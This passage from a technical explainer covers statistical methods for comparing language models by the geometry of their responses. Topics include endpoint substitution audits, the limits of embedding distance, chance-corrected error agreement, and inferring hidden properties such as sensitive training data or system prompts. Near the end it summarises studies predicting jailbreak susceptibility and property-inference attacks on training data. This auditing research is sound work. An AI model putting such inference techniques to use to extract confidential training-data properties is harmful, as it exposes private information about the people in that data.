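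The audit flagged each of 26 apparently honest endpoints in at most 6.9% of simulated audits. With 200 requests and 10% substitution, its power was at least 0.69 in 13 of 16 settings. The three exceptions all substituted Qwen3.6-27B for its successor, Qwen3.8-27B, and power was zero in one of them. Adapted versions of the MMD and rank tests had zero power in the two settings where the researchers compared all three methods at this budget. That comparison used thresholds high enough to tolerate every legitimate configuration, so it doesn't contradict the earlier results against a single reference.

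The gain comes from examining responses one by one, but the method requires the genuine model's weights, so a customer can't use it to check a reseller of a closed model.

### Detectable differences and important ones

A small p-value is evidence that two distributions differ, but not that the difference is large. Sejdinovic and colleagues show that when the distributions are equal, the estimate of MMD² shrinks in proportion to 1/*N* for samples of size *N*. With ten times as many responses, a test can therefore detect a squared distance about a tenth as large. Given enough data, it will reject equality even when the difference is too small for any user to notice.

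An estimated distance is more informative when compared with another. On the Wikipedia prompts, Gao and colleagues estimated an MMD² of 0.03 between Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B and the published weights. This was about the same as the distance between Llama 3 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model, so the deviation was substantial.

Two models separated by a large distance may not differ in what a user cares about. On a set of programming problems, the distance between two versions of a model explained only 39% of the variation in how much their accuracy differed. Some pairs were far apart because both versions failed but in different ways, such as when one wrote incorrect code and the other wrote nonsense.

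If only correctness matters, we can base the kernel on a score of 1 for each response that passes an automatic check and 0 for each that fails. The MMD then measures only differences in the pass rate on each prompt, so the test ignores changes in wording or style.

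## What a small distance does and does not mean

A small distance between two models can mean that they behave alike. But the embedding function may also barely capture the difference between their responses, or both models may be right so often that their responses cannot differ much.

### Which differences an embedding registers

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of two responses that define a linear graph, a row of points joined by lines. One correctly gives each end point a single connection. The other requires every point to have two connections, which describes a closed loop and contradicts its own example. The two embeddings still have a cosine similarity of 0.852, or a distance of 0.54. On a scale from 1 to 5, human annotators gave the pair 2 for overall similarity, 3 for meaning and 1 for form.

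This pair comes from a study of 90 pairs of responses, each pair written for the same open-ended prompt. Three of eight annotators rated each pair, first for overall similarity and a day later for meaning and form separately. Qiu and colleagues then compared the average ratings with embedding similarity and a range of other measures, including these:

- **BLEU** comes from machine translation. It measures how many runs of one to four consecutive words two texts share, with a penalty for short texts.
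- **InfoMatch** pairs each sentence in one response with the most similar sentence in the other, according to the same embedding model, and averages the similarities. It does this in both directions and takes the harmonic mean. If the two averages are 0.7 and 0.9, the score is 2 × 0.7 × 0.9 / (0.7 + 0.9) = 0.79.
- **List use** records whether the responses match in having a list or not having one.
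- **StyleDistance** is the similarity given by an embedding model that its developers trained on writing style instead of topic.

The table gives the rank correlation between each measure and the human ratings, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The correlation is 1 if both put the pairs in the same order and about 0 if they are unrelated.

| Measure | Overall | Meaning | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
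| Embedding similarity | 0.400 (0.209 to 0.561) | 0.417 (0.220 to 0.586) | 0.140 (−0.073 to 0.340) |
| BLEU | 0.608 (0.461 to 0.722) | 0.538 (0.358 to 0.688) | 0.325 (0.104 to 0.514) |
| InfoMatch | 0.593 (0.450 to 0.705) | 0.606 (0.462 to 0.722) | 0.263 (0.059 to 0.448) |
| List use | 0.205 (0.006 to 0.391) | 0.161 (−0.053 to 0.365) | 0.590 (0.458 to 0.708) |
| StyleDistance | 0.554 (0.398 to 0.675) | 0.415 (0.238 to 0.569) | 0.509 (0.329 to 0.657) |

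BLEU, which counts shared words, did better than a modern embedding model with eight billion parameters, but the study doesn't establish that BLEU is the better measure. The intervals for overall similarity overlap, though this alone isn't conclusive because both correlations come from the same 90 pairs, and the paper doesn't test the difference between them. The selection of pairs may also have disadvantaged the embedding. Qiu and colleagues discarded the 5% of pairs with the highest embedding similarity and the 5% with the lowest, which narrowed that measure's range. They also edited some responses to vary headings, lists and stock phrases while keeping the meaning.

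The annotators often disagreed about meaning. Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement score that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.329 for meaning and 0.606 for form. Noisy ratings limit how strongly any measure can correlate with them.

The evidence is clearer that the embedding captures little of a response's form. In a larger set of 500 pairs, embedding similarity had a rank correlation of 0.075 with similarity in length and −0.020 with whether the responses matched in their use of headings. Form also affected the annotators' overall ratings, even after Qiu and colleagues controlled for meaning. A DKPS built on such an embedding can therefore place a model that writes two plain sentences close to one that writes a page of bullet points.

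### Negation and wrong answers

Adding "not" to a sentence reverses its meaning but changes only one word. In an example from *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025), most of the general-purpose embedding models compared failed to place a headline much closer to its paraphrase than to its negation. *Can Your Model Tell a Negation from an Implicature?* (2024) found that models for identifying what a user wants placed explicit refusals closer to a request than indirect ways of making it. Such a model might put "I don't want to book a flight" nearer to "Book me a flight" than it puts "I have to be in Paris tomorrow".

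Work on embeddings that link text to sounds or images helps explain why. In one audio-language model, *The Sound of Absence* (2026) found that negating a sound changed the text embedding only 12% as much as naming a different sound. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) found that in a vision-language model, adding "not" shifted the text embedding by 31% of its length, in a fairly consistent direction across concepts. The embedding therefore contained the negation, but the negation had too little effect on similarity scores. If sentence embeddings behave the same way, a classifier trained on the response vectors could detect a difference that barely shows in the mean discrepancy.

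Two responses that differ only in their final answer are likely to be a small distance apart, even if one answer is wrong. Suppose two models write 300-word solutions to a mathematics problem with identical steps, but one makes an error in the last line and ends with 48 instead of 84. The embeddings will probably be close because nearly all the text is the same.

### How close is close

Qiu and colleagues also compared 18 recent models on 279 open-ended questions, with at least 30 responses per model and question. They put each measure on a common scale with the formula

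*N* = (*D*_random − *D*_inter) / (*D*_random − *D*_intra),

where *D*_intra is the average distance between responses from the same model to the same question, *D*_inter is the average for different models, and *D*_random is the average for random pairs of responses from the whole collection. A value of 1 means that different models differ no more than one model differs from itself.

For embeddings, the three distances (1 minus cosine similarity) were 0.101, 0.176 and 0.895, so *N* = 0.905. *N* was 0.805 for InfoMatch, 0.341 for BLEU and about 0.1 for a measure of whether responses opened or closed with a stock phrase such as "Great question!" Qiu and colleagues conclude that models "say similar things in different words". The choice of measure can also reverse a trend. Between the 2024 and 2026 releases of five model families, the average distance between models fell by 10.0% when measured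 with embeddings but rose by 9.6% when measured with InfoMatch.

The *N* of 0.905 is high largely because random pairs usually answer different questions and are therefore very far apart, so it does not mean that the models are almost interchangeable. After subtracting the variation within each model, the same figures imply an average squared distance of 2 × (0.176 − 0.101) = 0.15 between two models' mean responses. This corresponds to a distance of about 0.39, which a DKPS with enough replicates can easily detect.

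Schaeffer and colleagues make a similar objection to a study by Jiang and colleagues, which measured high similarity between models and treated 0.8 as a sign of convergence. Responses to different prompts had a median similarity of only 0.11, so any two responses on the same topic look alike by comparison. Among responses to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, 20 to 32% of pairs were above 0.8. The share for all pairs in Jiang and colleagues' data was about 61%, so some convergence remains, but less than the original comparison suggested. Judging whether a distance is small therefore requires comparing it with distances between responses that answer the same queries but clearly differ in the respect of interest.

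### Matching the measure to the question

When an embedding does not capture a difference that matters, the simplest remedy is to encode that difference directly. An auditor who cares whether models approve a loan can ask for a yes or no and encode only that word, and someone comparing mathematical ability can extract the final number. An evaluator can also strip irrelevant formatting from every response, and can translate responses into one language so that language does not dominate the distances. If style matters, a second map built with a style embedding may reveal differences that the first does not.

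InfoMatch and BLEU are harder to use in a DKPS. Both compare individual responses, so we can't average the replicates first, and the resulting distances aren't guaranteed to be of negative type. The adapter proposed in *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* avoids this problem because it modifies the embedding itself to make it more sensitive to negation. With any of these methods, people should rate a small sample of response pairs from the models under study, since an embedding that works well for news articles may work poorly for legal advice.

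### When models agree because they are right

Encoding only the final answer removes the embedding as a source of error, and it also makes the second problem easy to see. Suppose every query is a multiple-choice question and each model gives one answer. A one-hot vector has a 1 in the position of the chosen option and 0 everywhere else. Two identical answers are at distance zero, while two different answers have a squared distance of 1 + 1 = 2. Averaged over the questions, this gives

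*D* = √(2 × disagreement rate).

The DKPS distance is then just another way to express how often two models choose different options. The disagreement rates of 16 to 38% that Yang and Wang found on MMLU-Pro correspond to distances of 0.57 to 0.87.

As noted earlier, models that are usually right can't disagree often. Suppose two models have the same accuracy on questions with two options. If their errors are independent and their accuracy is *a*, they disagree on a share 2*a*(1 − *a*) of the questions. The largest possible disagreement, when they never miss the same question, is 2(1 − *a*) for accuracies of at least 50%:

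| Accuracy of both models | Distance with independent errors | Largest possible distance |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.98 | 1.26 |
| 90% | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| 99% | 0.20 | 0.20 |

A distance of 0.20 therefore means very different things depending on the models' accuracy. Two models with 99% accuracy can be this close even if they have no errors in common. Two models with 60% accuracy at the same distance disagree on 2% of the questions, but each gets 40% wrong, so they share almost all their errors.

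This distortion arises when models differ in accuracy. The strong models then end up close together near the answer key, whether or not they have anything else in common. Easy questions alone don't cause it, because adding questions that every model gets right shrinks all distances by the same factor and leaves the map's shape unchanged.

### Correcting for chance agreement

*Error consistency* corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement with the agreement we would expect from independent errors. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) introduced it to compare image classifiers with people, based on an older statistic called Cohen's kappa. If *o* is the share of questions on which two models are both right or both wrong, and their accuracies are *a*₁ and *a*₂, then

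*e* = *a*₁*a*₂ + (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂) and *κ* = (*o* − *e*)/(1 − *e*).

If two models with 90% accuracy were independent, their expected agreement would be *e* = 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. If they agree on 90% of the questions, *κ* = (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.44. A *κ* of 0 means they agree as often as independent models would, and 1 means they agree on every question.

With two options per question, *κ* also equals 1 minus the ratio of the squared DKPS distance to its expected value for independent models. In the example, the squared distance is 0.20 and the expected value is 0.36, so *κ* is again 1 − 0.20/0.36 = 0.44.

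When questions have more than two options, error consistency counts two different wrong answers as agreement. Goel and colleagues therefore proposed chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA), which counts only identical answers as agreement. To calculate expected agreement, they assume that each model spreads its errors evenly over the wrong options, so they divide the second term of *e* by the number of wrong options. Suppose two models miss the same 30 of 100 four-option questions but never choose the same wrong option. Error consistency is 1, while CAPA is (0.70 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52) = 0.375.

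CAPA can also use the probabilities that a model assigns to the options. The observed agreement is then the chance that answers sampled from the two models would match. An uncertain model can therefore score low even against itself. If a model gives each of two options a probability of 0.5 on every question, its CAPA with an exact copy is 0, even though the distance between their average responses is 0.

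Chance correction becomes unstable when errors are rare. If two models each miss one of 100 two-option questions, *κ* is 1 when they miss the same question and −0.01 when they don't. *CAPRA* (2026), a study of automated feedback on software designs, reports a case in which one reviewer passed nine of ten reports and another passed all ten. They agreed on 90%, but *κ* was 0 because chance alone would also give 90% agreement. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) calculated confidence intervals for well-known comparisons between image models and people. The intervals for individual models overlapped too much to resolve the differences between models.

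### How often models share errors

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used a simpler measure: how often two models choose the same option when both are wrong. They applied it to existing answers from two public leaderboards. On Helm, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, pairs agreed on 60% of their joint errors on average, compared with 33% expected if each model picked a wrong option at random. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figures were 42% and 13%.

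A regression showed that models agreed more on their errors if they came from the same company or had the same base architecture. More accurate models also agreed more. The Helm regression predicts that two models of average accuracy from different companies will agree on 60% of their joint errors, rising to 74% if each model is one standard deviation more accurate.

Goel and colleagues found a similar trend with CAPA. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. On MMLU-Pro and another difficult benchmark, more accurate models had higher CAPA, so their agreement exceeded what accuracy alone would produce.

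Shared errors matter when one model grades another. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the free-text answers of 39 models without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after controlling for accuracy (partial correlations between 0.35 and 0.65). For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% on the multiple-choice versions of the questions and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51%. Goel and colleagues caution that this correlation does not show that similarity causes the bias.

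Shared errors can also make majority voting less accurate. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but their majority vote was right on 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The study attributes the vote's poor result to shared errors, though an equal vote also lets weaker models outvote the best one.

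### Other reasons for shared errors

Models can share errors without having similar training or reasoning, because some properties of a test produce the same pattern:

Variation in question difficulty can raise *κ* even when two models' errors are independent on every question. Suppose both models always get half the questions right because they are easy, and guess independently on the other half, which have two options each. Both models have 75% accuracy and agree on 75% of the questions. The expected agreement is 0.625, so *κ* = 0.33. Goel and colleagues found only slightly higher similarity on harder questions and concluded that difficulty does not explain their trend.

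Two unrelated models may choose the same wrong option because it is tempting. If most people who miss a question choose option B, the models may too. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, correct for this by using all the other models to estimate how often two wrong answers to a question match. Their main formula uses each model's overall error rate, so it does not correct for question difficulty.

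*Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) studied 24 models and rotated the order of the answer options. Apart from overall skill, the largest pattern in the errors followed the options' letters rather than their content, and it depended mostly on one small model. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) therefore rejects a flat one-in-three baseline for four-option questions. Instead, it shuffles each model's wrong answers among the questions, which preserves any preference for particular letters.

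**Mistakes in the answer key.** *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) matched 5,984 questions from MMLU, the benchmark behind the Helm data, to an earlier review that had flagged 6.25% of them as errors. If all those keys were wrong, two perfect models would both score 93.75% and give the same answer to every question they were marked wrong on. Mistakes in the key matter more as models improve, because they account for a growing share of the answers marked wrong.

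These explanations probably account for part of the trend with accuracy, because the questions that two strong models both miss are a small and unusual set in which tempting options and wrong answer keys are likely to be more common. They are unlikely to account for all of it. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked 15 models to estimate quantities, so there were no tempting options. The average correlation between two models' errors was still 0.83, or about 0.65 with methods less sensitive to extreme values. Only 5.5% of the questions had suspect answers, and removing those questions made little difference. Models from the same family did not have clearly more similar errors than other models, which differs from Kim and colleagues' result.

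### Whether embedding distance predicts shared errors

In a test of 38 models, Tieman and Markou found that distances from ordinary prompts did not identify models that make different mistakes. They embedded responses to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how often each pair of models gave the same wrong answer on ten benchmarks, corrected for chance. After controlling for accuracy, the average rank correlation between embedding distance and shared errors was −0.019, with an interval from −0.108 to 0.070. Models with more distant responses therefore shared about as many errors as models with similar ones. Two stronger embedding models gave a slightly negative correlation.

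A measure based on file compression did better. If two responses contain similar sequences of characters, compressing them together saves more space than compressing them separately. Tieman and Markou shuffled each response to estimate how much of this saving would be expected from length and the mix of characters alone, then subtracted that amount. With accuracy and embedding distance held fixed, the measure's correlation with shared errors was −0.216 (−0.309 to −0.122). The effect is modest, but groups of five models chosen for high diversity on this measure gave 11.4 wrong majority answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for groups of similar accuracy.

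Their embedding distance differs slightly from the one used in the DKPS because it does not subtract the variation within each model. They also ran an analysis that removes each model's typical level from both measures, where subtracting that variation would make no difference. In that analysis, embedding distance had a small additional association with shared errors, between −0.063 and −0.105. A DKPS built from open-ended prompts is therefore a poor guide to which models will catch each other's mistakes.

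### Choosing between raw and corrected agreement

Raw distance is the right quantity for judging whether responses would change if one model replaced another. A company that switches providers wants the same answers as before, regardless of whether the two models agree because they are both right or because they share a misconception. The same applies to checking whether an endpoint still serves the same model.

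Corrected agreement is more useful for deciding whether a second model adds an independent check, as in voting, grading or reviewing, but the right measure depends on the task. Suppose two models each miss ten of 100 questions. They have only one missed question in common, and they give the same wrong answer to it. Their agreement on joint errors is 100%, but their error consistency is 0, and each model correctly answers nine of the ten questions the other misses.

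Shared errors are better evidence of a common origin than shared correct answers, which unrelated models can reach independently. Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 were both wrong on about 22% of the Helm questions and chose the same option on 99.87% of those, differing on only about four of roughly 3,000. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two models, but neither tempting wrong options nor mistakes in the answer key could plausibly produce such a close match.

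Corrected agreement is less suited to drawing a map. Each pair of models has its own expected agreement, so when models differ in accuracy, a table of 1 − *κ* may not correspond to squared distances between points. The correction also requires an answer key, which open-ended prompts don't have. For those prompts, the best available substitute is to compare models of similar ability and judge the distance between them against the distance between responses that people agree are different.

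## Inferring hidden properties from a model's neighbours

The DKPS predicted shared errors poorly in Tieman and Markou's test, but other properties are easier to detect from a model's responses. Suppose an auditor knows which models were trained on confidential documents and which were not. If a new model responds like the ones that were, that is some evidence that its developer used such documents too.

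### From a position to a prediction

We start with *n* reference models, each with a known label *y*. The label can be a category, such as whether the training data included confidential documents, or a number, such as the average toxicity of the model's responses. We send the same queries to the reference models and the new model, and use the responses to place all the models on one map. We then train an ordinary classifier or regressor on the reference models' positions and labels, and use it to predict the new model's label from its position.

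The simplest rule is to copy the label of the nearest reference model. Suppose models A, B and C from the earlier three-model map have toxicity scores of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.60, and a new model lies at (0.6, 0). Its distances to them are 0.26, 0.76 and 1.33, so the nearest-neighbour prediction is A's score, 0.10. Averaging the scores of the two nearest models would give 0.15, and averaging all three, which ignores the map, would give 0.30.

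Helm and colleagues (2024) include the new model when they build the map and hide only its label. If the new model arrives after the map is built, the out-of-sample formulas can place it, usually with a slight loss of accuracy.

### Two theorems

The 2024 paper (*Findings of ACL 2025*) proves that predictions from estimated perspectives approach those from the true ones. Let *T*ₙ be the true perspectives of *n* reference models with their labels, and let *T̂*ₙ be the same list with estimated perspectives. Let *h*(·; *T*ₙ) be a prediction rule trained on *T*ₙ, and let *R* be its risk, the average loss on a new model. The loss could be the squared error or a count of wrong labels.

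**Theorem 1.** For every fixed *n*, *R*(*h*(·; *T̂*ₙ)) → *R*(*h*(·; *T*ₙ)) as *m*, *r* → ∞. As the numbers of queries and replicates grow, the effect of noise in the map on the average loss shrinks to zero.

**Theorem 2.** Suppose *R*(*h*(·; *T*ₙ)) → *R*\* as *n* → ∞, where *R*\* is the lowest risk that any rule of the chosen type can achieve. Then *R*(*h*(·; *T̂*ₙ)) → *R*\* as *n*, *m*, *r* → ∞. So if a rule's risk converges to *R*\* when it is trained on true perspectives, it also does when the rule is trained on estimated ones.

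The proofs assume that predictions don't change when the whole map rotates or shifts, and that they change only slightly when the positions change slightly. The nearest-neighbour rule meets the first condition, but its prediction jumps wherever a new model is equally far from two reference models. It also generally fails the premise of Theorem 2. If models at the same position can have different labels, its squared error tends to twice the lowest possible value, because the neighbour's label varies as well as the new model's. Averaging over more neighbours as *n* grows solves this.

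A more serious problem is that the theorems divide the mean discrepancy by *m*. This makes the true map collapse to a point, as in the 2024 consistency theorems, and a point contains no information about the labels. The problem doesn't affect the experiments, because rescaling a map doesn't change which models are neighbours.

The theorems also let *r* grow, but all three experiments use *r* = 1. Acharyya and colleagues concede that the cost of collecting many responses makes the theoretical limit unrealistic. The sampling bias at *r* = 1 is probably harmless when the models are versions of one base model with the same settings. In a more varied collection, it could make a less variable reference model wrongly appear to be the nearest neighbour.

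### What a perspective loses

Both theorems concern the best prediction from a model's perspective, which may be much worse than the best prediction from the model itself. Suppose half the models were trained on a secret document and respond differently from the others only when asked about it. If no query is about the document, the two groups have the same perspectives, and no rule that uses only perspectives can label the models better than chance. Someone who knew the models' responses to every possible query could label them all correctly.

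Helm and colleagues write this gap as |*R*\*(*P*_ψY) − *R*\*(*P*_fY)|, the difference between the lowest possible risk given the perspective and the lowest possible risk given the full model. They say their results don't bound its size, and they expect it to be hard to understand in general. Even the full model may not determine the label, since different training data can produce the same responses.

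Helm and colleagues partly close the gap in their 2026 paper on classification. They prove that the risk of the best classifier on the map can get arbitrarily close to the lowest risk achievable with the full model, given enough queries, labelled models and dimensions. The queries must cover every relevant difference, and the embedding must give different responses different vectors. The distance must also separate any two different response distributions, so the result doesn't cover the mean discrepancy when responses vary.

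This last condition matters for generation settings because raising the temperature can spread out a model's responses without moving their average much. Baum, Acharyya and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering manifold structure in LLM responses through a joint Euclidean mirror*, therefore use the Wasserstein distance, which pairs the responses from two samples so that the total distance within pairs is as small as possible. If one model's responses are −1 and 1 and another's are −2 and 2, the averages are equal but the Wasserstein distance is 1. Baum and colleagues map samples with known settings, fit a surface through the points, and use it to estimate the settings behind an unlabelled sample. In their experiments with language models, different settings moved the responses in distinct directions on the map. The theory assumes that points in a low-dimensional space can match the Wasserstein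 distances exactly, which they acknowledge is a strong assumption.

### "Was RA Fisher great?"

The Fisher experiment tests whether a model's position predicts its response to a question outside the query set. The label is a model's share of yes answers to "Was RA Fisher great?" Helm and colleagues built the map by sending each of the 550 versions of Llama 2 up to 100 other questions about Fisher, which ChatGPT had written. They then predicted each model's label from its nearest neighbour.

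Adding queries reduced the prediction error for every number of models. Adding models also reduced it, but made little difference when there were few queries.

The 550 versions use only 50 different sentences about Fisher, plus ten copies of each made by adding the name of a fruit, such as "banana". A model's nearest neighbour may therefore have a copy of the same sentence, in which case the task is little more than recognising a near-duplicate. Helm and colleagues accept that the copies probably affect the size of the error, but they doubt that the copies affect how it changes with the numbers of models and queries. However, some of the benefit of adding models probably comes from adding duplicates. A given model has about a 15% chance of sharing its sentence with another in a random sample of 10 of the 550 versions, and about an 87% chance in a sample of 100.

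### Adapters trained on sensitive data

The second experiment is closer to a real audit. Helm and colleagues made 50 models by fine-tuning Llama 2 with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, called an adapter, and leaves the original weights fixed. They trained each adapter on 500 question-answer pairs from Yahoo! Answers, a collection with ten topics. They treated "Politics & Government" as sensitive and six other topics as not sensitive. Half the adapters were trained only on non-sensitive data, and the other half on mixtures with varying amounts of sensitive data.

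The researchers built one kind of map from queries on the sensitive topic and another from "orthogonal" queries, which covered the three topics they had kept out of training. On each map they trained Fisher's linear discriminant, a classifier that separates two groups along the direction in which they are furthest apart relative to the spread within each. Ten sensitive queries gave about the same error as 50 orthogonal ones, so the choice of queries mattered as much as their number.

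They also checked whether a model's position along this direction reflected how much sensitive data it had. Kendall's tau measures this as the share of pairs of models that have the same order on both quantities, minus the share that have opposite orders.

| Ten queries from | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the same order | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive topic | 0.42 | 71% | below 0.01 |
| Orthogonal topics | 0.08 | 54% | 0.57 |

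The p-value of 0.57 matches a tau of 0.08 for 25 models, not 50, so the correlation apparently covers only the adapters with some sensitive data. This makes the correlation more convincing, because the classifier learned only whether a model had such data, not how much. But a straight line explained only 37% of the variation, so a model's position indicates the amount only roughly at best.

With enough orthogonal queries, the classifier still did better than chance. Helm and colleagues suggest that political text differs from the other topics in general word use, and that training on it also changes responses to unrelated questions. This helps detection, but it also means the classifier may respond to a general shift in style. The experiment had no adapters trained on public material that resembles the sensitive data, such as newspaper articles about politics, so it can't show whether the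 method would wrongly flag such adapters.

In the 2026 paper, Helm and colleagues repeated the experiment with 100 adapters of a different base model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Sensitive queries again worked best. They added two tasks in which the hidden property was not in the weights at all:

- **Hidden instructions.** They gave 100 versions of Mistral Small different system prompts, the standing instructions that a provider places before a conversation. Half of these contained a sentence telling the model to favour natural, time-tested approaches when giving advice.
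- **Restricted documents.** They connected 120 versions of Ministral 8B to documents about a fictional company. Some versions could also retrieve internal finance or personnel files.

Classification was better than chance on both tasks, even with queries that had no obvious connection to the hidden property. In all these experiments, however, the models in each collection shared one base model, and the researchers knew every model's label because they had assigned it.

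More queries can't make up for too few labelled models. In a simulation from the same paper, each model had ten yes-or-no traits, and its class depended on whether the number of yes traits was even or odd. There are 1,024 combinations of traits, and with only 100 models, the classification error stayed near 50% regardless of the number of queries.

### Toxicity and bias in one family

The third experiment in the 2024 paper used 58 public models that Helm and colleagues had not built. The models belong to the family tree of AlphaMonarch-7B, which goes back to Mistral 7B. Many are fine-tuned versions of other models in the tree, and others are merges, which combine the weights of several models into one.

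To measure toxicity, the team sent each model prompts from a dataset called Real Toxicity Prompts and averaged the scores that an automatic classifier gave to its responses. They measured bias in the same way with another dataset and classifier. They then hid one model's score at a time and compared three predictions:

- the average score of all the other models
- the average score of the models directly linked to it in the family tree, by fine-tuning or merging
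- the score of its nearest neighbour in the DKPS

With enough queries, the nearest neighbour in the DKPS gave the best predictions of both toxicity and bias. This is useful because an outsider with only API access usually doesn't know how the models are related. But the collection contains many closely related models, so there is often a very similar one whose score can be used as the prediction.

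Helm and colleagues also compared the time their method takes with the time needed to generate and score 2,000 responses from Mistral 7B. The time was roughly proportional to the number of queries, so 20 queries would take about a hundredth as long as 2,000. This comparison excludes the work on the reference models, which the team treats as one-time work that users would have to do anyway to compare models. If nobody had scored the other 57 models, they would require 114,000 responses. Using 200 queries instead of 2,000 saves 1,800 responses per new model, so the method would need 64 new models to save more responses than the reference models required. It makes more sense when the reference scores and responses already exist.

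The comparison also omits an alternative that needs no reference models. The map for toxicity uses responses to the toxicity prompts themselves, so one could run the toxicity classifier on those few responses and average the scores.

### A test across 24 providers

Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, included this alternative in a test on a much more varied collection of models. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a model produce something it should refuse. The label was the share of 2,622 prompts, most of them harmful, that a model answered instead of refusing. They predicted this share for 79 models from 24 providers, repeatedly choosing 50 as reference models and testing on the other 29.

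With five prompts, combining the DKPS with the new model's own score on those prompts was more accurate than using the average for other models from the same provider. In the best combination, the model's own score had a weight of 17% with one prompt and 84% with 50 prompts. Neighbours are therefore most useful when there are too few responses to measure the property directly.

The Rasch model, an established method from educational testing, also performed well. It uses the reference models' results to estimate how difficult each prompt is, then adjusts for that difficulty when scoring the new model. With ten or more prompts, it beat the DKPS alone. But the methods complemented each other, and with five prompts, combining all three gave an average error of 0.108, compared with 0.125 for the Rasch model.

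Harmless prompts predicted jailbreak susceptibility about as well as a typical category of harmful prompts did. This is stronger evidence that a model's position on the map can reveal a hidden property, because harmless prompts don't test that property directly. Helm and colleagues interpret the map as capturing a model's general behaviour rather than specific weaknesses.

The split into reference and test models was random, so many test models had related models from the same provider among the references. The results are therefore weaker evidence about models from a provider with no models in the reference set.

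### Reference models from a different base

An independent group at the University of California, San Diego, tested what happens when the reference models don't share the new model's base. Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?*, fine-tuned models on conversations between patients and doctors and tried to infer the share of female patients. They compared two approaches:

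- **Counting.** Ask the model to generate patient messages and count how many come from women. This requires no reference models.
- **Shadow models.** Train at least 35 reference models on data with known shares of women, record how often each uses telltale words such as "his" or "ovaries", and learn to predict the share from these frequencies. This resembles inference in the DKPS, but with word counts in place of embeddings.

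The true shares were 30%, 50% and 70%. For Llama 1, the average errors in percentage points were:

| Method | Trained on whole conversations | Trained only on doctors' answers |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | 2.6 | 17.8 |
| Shadow models | 3.3 | 8.5 |

Counting worked well enough when the model had learned to write both sides of the conversation. Shadow models worked much better than counting when the model had learned only the doctors' answers, which reveal less about a patient's gender.

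That advantage depended on knowing the base model. When Huang and colleagues trained the shadow models from Llama 3 but applied them to Llama 1, the error for models trained only on answers rose from about 7 points to 20 when the true share was 30% or 70%, the same error as always guessing 50%. For models trained on whole conversations, changing the base model made little difference.

A developer can also hide such a property. Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks*, trained a model further to steer its responses towards a chosen ratio, which made the true ratio harder to infer.

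### Evidence about an unrelated model

The models in the adapter experiment differed almost only in their training topics, so a difference in position probably reflected those topics. A commercial model from another developer also differs in its base model, later training and default instructions, any of which could move it across the boundary between the two classes. The classifier would return a label even if the new model were unlike all the reference models.

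*TokenPrint* (2026), a study of how to trace a model's origin, states that similar behaviour can show that two models' training data overlapped, but not how the overlap came about. It therefore relies on how much closer the best match is than other candidates, rather than on a single similarity score. *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?* (2026) uses a similar safeguard to detect copied system prompts. It compares the suspect's average embedded responses with those of both the original and unrelated prompts.

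The equivalent for inference in the DKPS is to include reference models that resemble the new one in every known respect but have different labels. An auditor should also hold out whole model families when testing the classifier, since holding out one model at a time leaves its close relatives in the training set. If the new model is much further from its nearest neighbour than the reference models are from theirs, the prediction has little support.

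The proportion of flagged models that have the property also depends on how common the property is. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 90% of models with sensitive training data and 90% of those without. In a balanced collection like the 50 adapters, 90% of the models it flags have such data. If only 20 of 1,000 models have it, the classifier will flag 18 of them along with 98 others, so about 84% of the flagged models will not have such data.

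## Choosing queries that tell models apart

As the 2024 adapter experiment suggested, a few well-chosen queries can tell models apart as well as many others can. Responses to a signal query separate the models in the respect of interest, while responses to an orthogonal query do not. An auditor who knows what to look for can write signal queries by hand. Helm and colleagues expected that an auditor without this knowledge could not tell in advance which of two sources of queries would work better.

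In their 2026 paper on classification, Helm and colleagues formalized the distinction as the discriminative factorization and showed how to estimate from responses which queries carry signal.

### Splitting a distance into directions

The factorization writes the squared distance between models *f* and *f*′ on a query *q* as a sum over *s* directions:

*d*²(*f*, *f*′ on *q*) = Σ_ℓ *α*_ℓ(*q*) *φ*_ℓ(*f*, *f*′).

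A direction is one way the models can differ, such as how much political text they trained on. The weight *α*_ℓ(*q*), between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the query *q* brings out direction ℓ. The sensitivity *φ*_ℓ(*f*, *f*′), which is never negative, measures how far apart the models *f* and *f*′ are in that direction. The distance can be the energy distance or any other distance whose square is of negative type.

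Suppose models A, B and C trained on no political text, some, and a lot. There is one direction, with sensitivity 0.25 for A and B, 0.25 for B and C, and 1 for A and C. Multiplying by the weights gives the squared distances:

| Query | Weight | A and B | B and C | A and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What are the laws on fireworks? | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
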